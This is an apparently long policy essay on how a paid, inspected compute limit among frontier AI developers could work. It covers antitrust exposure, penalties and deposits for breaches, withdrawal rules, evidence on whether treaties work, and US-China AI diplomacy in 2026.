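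In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler was not fined because it reported the cartel. AI developers who agreed to limit compute would say that, unlike the carmakers, they were holding back a technology that might cause harm rather than one that would have reduced it. Article 101 gives them some room to argue this, because it permits an agreement that meets all four of its conditions: the agreement must promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, impose no more restrictions than necessary and not eliminate competition.

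A listed company's directors must also consider its shareholders. Most large US developers are incorporated in Delaware, where courts rarely second-guess directors who make an informed decision in good faith and without a conflict of interest. A board could therefore accept a costly limit if it recorded sensible reasons, such as avoiding an accident or a harsher law. Anthropic's directors have more freedom than most because the company is a public benefit corporation, whose board must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of other people.

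That deference does not extend to knowingly breaking the law, so directors would want a legal opinion on antitrust before signing. US securities rules might require the company to disclose a major contract within four business days of signing it, so a consortium should not promise developers that their terms will stay secret.

### Locking in the leaders

Smaller developers have a different complaint, which an antitrust exemption would not address. In New England Public Media's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the leaders, and argues that an industry-wide freeze would hand the market to whoever has the best model today. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, says a private slowdown would entrench the few companies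 that already have the most compute, capital and distribution.

These critics compete with the companies they criticise, but some people with no commercial interest agree with them. Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, says smaller rivals that can no longer compete on quality will have to sell themselves to an incumbent or close. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and argue that companies can hold safety talks without one.

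The objection that limits favour large companies is strongest when every developer faces the same percentage cap. Under a 10% research cap, a developer with a million chips could use 100,000 for research, while one with 50,000 chips could use only 5,000. The larger developer would keep its 20-to-1 advantage. A ceiling of 50,000 research chips per developer would restrain the larger developer without affecting the smaller one.

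Limits that bind only the largest developers would help their rivals catch up. If the leaders stopped and Bellamy's institute kept its present pace, it would match them in about six months. This answers the charge that limits favour large companies, but it creates a safety problem because a developer with no limit would then be at the frontier. A smaller developer's exemption should end when its compute or capabilities reach a set level, however small its revenue. That compute level would have to fall as algorithms improve, so the limits would gradually apply to smaller companies.

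The critics also assume that their companies would catch up without a limit. If AI systems increasingly speed up research at the companies that own the best ones, the gap could widen instead. A limit on the leaders might then be the smaller developers' best chance of staying in the market, though it is too early to know.

A charter could adopt several of these replies by setting the limit as a fixed amount of compute instead of a percentage and charging inspection fees in proportion to compute. If developers split the inspection budget sketched earlier equally, each would pay $28 million, which is trivial for Anthropic but 5.6% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. The charter could also let smaller developers appeal to the tribunal. The limit could expire after, say, two years unless a public authority renews it following a competition review. Mondaq recommends other safeguards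 that a charter could include, such as defining the joint work narrowly and strictly limiting the sharing of sensitive information. Developers should not use the consortium's meetings to discuss prices, customers or release dates.

None of these clauses would give developers immunity. A public authority would still have to impose the limit, or Congress would have to authorise the agreement.

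## Breach, withdrawal and parties that stay outside

A lawful and well-funded limit can still end early. A restrained party may break it, a contributor may stop paying for it, or developers outside it may catch up until the limit no longer gains anyone time. The parties should agree in advance how to respond to each case, while nobody knows who will need the response.

### When a restrained party breaks the limit

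Most breaches will probably be small and open to dispute, such as a research share of 11% under a 10% cap. A charge proportional to the excess, like the one in the Multilateral Fund's agreement with China, suits such breaches. If a developer with a million H100s had to pay about $15,500 for each chip-year over the cap, twice the yearly cost of owning a chip, one percentage point of excess would cost it about $39 million a quarter. That would be enough to make its managers careful.

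The same charge would not stop a developer that gave up on the cap. If it went from 10% to the 66% in Dean and Larsen's example of an unrestricted company, it would owe about $2.2 billion a quarter, less than the roughly $3 billion a quarter Anthropic was already spending on compute for training, research and internal use in early 2026. A developer that commits a large breach therefore has to lose its deposit as well.

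A developer can lose a deposit only once, and afterwards it still has its chips. If inspectors are as reliable as in the earlier example of an $11.1 billion stake, deterring a breach worth $3 billion requires a stake of $6.7 billion. A developer that forfeited $6.7 billion from an $11.1 billion deposit would have $4.4 billion left at stake, too little to deter a second such breach. The contract should require the developer to refill the deposit before the next quarter and treat a refusal as withdrawal.

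A consortium could respond in steps:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Small excess that the developer reports itself | Proportional charge, and a smaller allowance next quarter |
| Repeated or unexplained excess | Payments go into escrow, and inspectors visit more often |
| Large deliberate breach | Loss of the deposit, and no new chips |
| Inspectors refused entry | The same as for a deliberate breach, after ten days' warning |

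The main weakness of graduated steps is that they are slow. A two-week training run could finish before the consortium gets past the second step. In such a case, the inspectors' power to order a temporary halt matters more than any penalty.

Suspending payments is quick, but it removes the restrained party's reason to comply, as KEDO found when it stopped its oil shipments. Continuing to pay a small part of the money for as long as inspectors have access, whatever they find, might give a party in breach a reason to let them stay.

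Cutting off a developer's chip supply works slowly, because the developer keeps the chips it has. If its rivals double their compute each year and it starts level with them, it takes a year to fall to half their compute. The threat is also weaker against China than against an American company, because the United States already withholds its best chips from China. The most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says they have ordered few of them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), so ending those sales would do China little harm.

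If one party breaches the limit, the charter could let the other restrained parties match the breach but not exceed it. If one developer raised its research share to 20%, for example, the others could do the same until it came back under the cap. Freeing them from the limit completely would let one breach end it for everyone, while holding them to it would leave them behind the party that cheated.

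Software could carry out some of these penalties automatically. *Smart treaties* (2025) examines whether states could enforce penalties with blockchain programs that move money once a stated condition is met. This would prevent a contributor from blocking a forfeiture at the last moment. The harder problem would remain, because someone would still have to tell the program that a breach had occurred.

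### Idle chips and slower measures

A paused data centre can resume work within hours or days, so the other parties would have little warning of a breach. Negotiators faced a similar problem with Iran's nuclear programme and designed the 2015 agreement around "breakout time", the time Iran would need to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb. Iran put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into monitored storage and shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium. The United States estimated that this lengthened the breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

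A compute limit could use measures that take longer to undo. The times below are rough guesses.

| Measure | What the restrained party must do to resume | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chips stay installed but idle, or serve customers | Start different software | Hours or days |
| Inspectors seal the fast network equipment in storage | Break the seals, then refit and test the equipment | Weeks |
| A neutral country holds the chips | Recover or replace them | Months |
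| The owner destroys the chips | Buy new ones | Months to years, depending on supply |

If refitting the network took six weeks, a developer that broke its pledge would finish the two-week run about eight weeks after it started to cheat. Inspectors would also have a broken seal as evidence from the first day, so they wouldn't need to interpret what the chips were doing.

Measures that take longer to reverse cost more. Destroying 100,000 H100s would waste about $3.1 billion at the price used earlier, and a developer whose network is in storage may be unable to serve some of its customers. These measures also weaken the restrained party's position if the contributors default, because it can no longer threaten to resume quickly. A sensible order would start with a pause and move to sealed storage once the contributors had been paying for about a year.

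### When a contributor leaves

A party that accepts limits can comply with them and still lose the promised benefits. In May 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran had stayed within the limits. European governments tried to preserve Iran's trade, but most companies would not risk American penalties. Iran waited a year and then exceeded the limits in steps, announcing a new step about every 60 days. In 2023 a Pentagon official estimated that Iran could produce enough fissile material for one bomb in about 12 days.

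Besides the year's money paid in advance, the charter could require each contributor to keep another year's share in escrow, which would go to the restrained parties if the contributor withdrew. The largest contributor's share in the earlier example would be $480 million. But legislatures may refuse to tie up money this way, and nobody can make a government refill the account.

A notice period for withdrawal gives the remaining parties time to replace lost funding or prepare for the end of the limit. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. When it left in January 2003, it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. A compute agreement should require a party that suspends its withdrawal to give the full notice again if it later decides to leave. A restrained party's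 notice period should last at least as long as the others need to resume their own work.

A compute agreement that the parties renew every two years, with money at stake in each term, could bind them more tightly than a ten-year agreement without penalties. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko argued that treaties signal more commitment than executive agreements, which a US president makes without the Senate's approval, because treaties last longer. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, disputes that longer duration means more commitment. Compute limits give a practical reason to agree with her, because a FLOP cap goes out of date quickly.

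### What studies of many treaties find

The largest review of whether treaties work, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, offers some support for putting money at stake. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) searched about 24,000 records for quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries. They found 224 relevant studies, 82 of which reported their results in enough detail to combine. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

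Trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects their members intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. In those fields, the team compared four design features: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Mathieu Poirier, a member of the team, defines enforcement as the possibility of a specific sanction or consequence from a court, committee or other legal authority. Examples include fines and expulsion.

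Poirier and Hoffman conclude in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. If they are right, a compute agreement based only on disclosure and audits would probably disappoint.

One reason for caution is that the states that join a treaty differ from those that stay out, so a study may credit the treaty with something its members would have done anyway. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, reran 94 statistical tests from 16 studies to see how serious this problem is. They found that membership of the World Trade Organization or its predecessor, GATT, had a "significant" effect on 34% of outcomes with little or no theoretical connection to it, when chance alone should produce about 5% at the usual significance threshold. The article predates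 the review by six years but bears on one of the review's more surprising results, a link between GATT and a large fall in child labour.

The dispute predates both papers. In 2005, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* answered a critic who had attributed treaty effects to selection, meaning that states join treaties they already intend to follow. It argued that a treaty can both attract such states and change their behavior, so evidence of selection does not disprove an effect on behavior. The same doubt about selection applies to enforcement clauses, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they expect to keep.

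The method also has a weakness. The team converted results into Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. If a treaty's estimated effect is 1 and the standard error is 0.5, Z is 2. With four times as much data, the standard error would halve and Z would be 4, even though the estimated effect was still 1. The combined figures are therefore better evidence that enforcement matters than of how large its effect is.

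Some enforcement clauses are also weak. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Sometimes Supports International Treaty Enforcement* points out that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can only recommend collective measures and refer grave cases to the UN Security Council, which did not deter Syria's gas attacks. The deposits described earlier would be much stronger than these measures, and stronger than most of the clauses in the review.

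The review found larger effects for treaties that fewer countries had negotiated, and Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five. This seems to conflict with the common belief, described in *The Breakdown of International Treaties* (2018), that overwhelming support makes defection less likely. Large negotiations may weaken the text until everyone can sign it. A compute limit could begin with very few parties because few countries have frontier developers. An agreement between only the United States and China would fall outside the review's sample.

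### When outsiders catch up

Competition can lead a company to drop a safety commitment, as happened at Anthropic. From 2023, its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

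The new condition is understandable, because a company that stops alone may only give the lead to a less careful competitor. But it weakens the promise most when the race is close, and it might never be met if American frontier companies are as close together as Amodei says. Anthropic also wrote the original pledge, judged its own compliance and changed the text itself, without losing a deposit. Its six-week delay in November shows that it may still hold back by choice, but a contributor would want to pay for more than voluntary restraint.

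A consortium's contract could loosen the limit by a set amount once an unrestrained developer came within, say, three months of the leaders, and the inspectors could decide when that had happened. The weak point is measuring that gap, since restrained developers would have a reason to exaggerate how close their rivals were.

The earlier estimates, that Chinese models are at most 6 to 12 months behind (Amodei) and that his own institute's model is about six months behind (Bellamy), come from people with a stake in the answer. Bessent, who defends the export controls, says China is probably "many years behind" in building its own chips, which is a separate question from how far its models lag. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so Amodei's figure also roughly indicates how far open-weight models lag. Anyone can download these models, and inspectors cannot recall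 the copies.

Suppose outsiders are *L* months behind and keep moving at the leaders' old pace, while the leaders slow to a fraction *s* of it. The outsiders catch up after *L* ÷ (1 − *s*) months. If the lead is six months, they catch up in six months when the leaders stop completely and in twelve when the leaders move at half speed. In both cases the leaders end up six months behind where they would have been. The leaders can delay the frontier only by about the length of their lead, however they spread out the restraint. A six-month delay is shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei asked for in his first essay.

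If chip controls slowed outsiders to three-quarters of their previous pace, the half-speed limit would last 24 months and delay the frontier by 12 months. Outsiders who learn from the leaders' models and published methods would also slow down when the leaders did. But a stolen model could eliminate the lead immediately.

### The US-China dialogue

The lasting way to deal with parties that stay outside is to bring them in, which for frontier AI mainly means China. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes texts from the two governments that are nearly identical, but the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese one uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree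 to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences. A week later, the governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

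Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI [superintelligence]", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi called on both countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese account of the meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism.

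The next day Bessent announced one result, an understanding that AI should not launch major military operations without a human. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding appeared in no written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

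Neither the United States nor China has announced an agreement to slow development. Before the September meeting, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, had urged them to give safety work time to catch up. Instead, the United States tightened its controls on chips and remote access three days before the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the chip disputes unresolved. The two presidents plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

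AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors inside laboratories and data centres could make unapproved training runs extremely hard to conceal. This is plausible for large known sites but less so for hidden clusters. Neither government has offered to admit the other's inspectors.

The dialogue could still help a consortium. Two governments that share methods for testing models will find it easier to agree later on what an inspector should measure. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that both would gain, because Chinese researchers have been inventive with much less computing power and Chinese regulators have years of experience with compulsory registration and testing of models. If the two sides ever agreed to a limit, an incident channel could also carry the first notice of a suspected breach.

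### A limit in one country

Supporters of a purely American limit think the country can safely adopt one. *America First*, a newsletter essay, argues that only the United States can produce a frontier model and raises the possibility that it could therefore pace AI progress alone. On this view, waiting for China means giving up a chance to slow AI progress now. American developers also race mainly against one another, so a limit on all of them would remove that pressure even if China did nothing.

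Bessent, by contrast, says American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says attackers already use. A limit that ended that lead would leave the United States less protected, and it might not reduce the worldwide risk if a Chinese developer built the same system a few months later. China would also have less reason to negotiate for American restraint if it was already getting it without giving anything in return.

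The disagreement depends largely on how much of the lead a limit would use up. A full halt for a year would probably use all of it. A six-week wait before each new generation of models uses much less, and audited compute reports use almost none. American companies could therefore start with audits, a common way of counting compute and short waiting periods, while better security against theft protects the lead in the meantime. They could also agree in advance to a stricter cap that takes effect only when Chinese developers accept one that inspectors can check.
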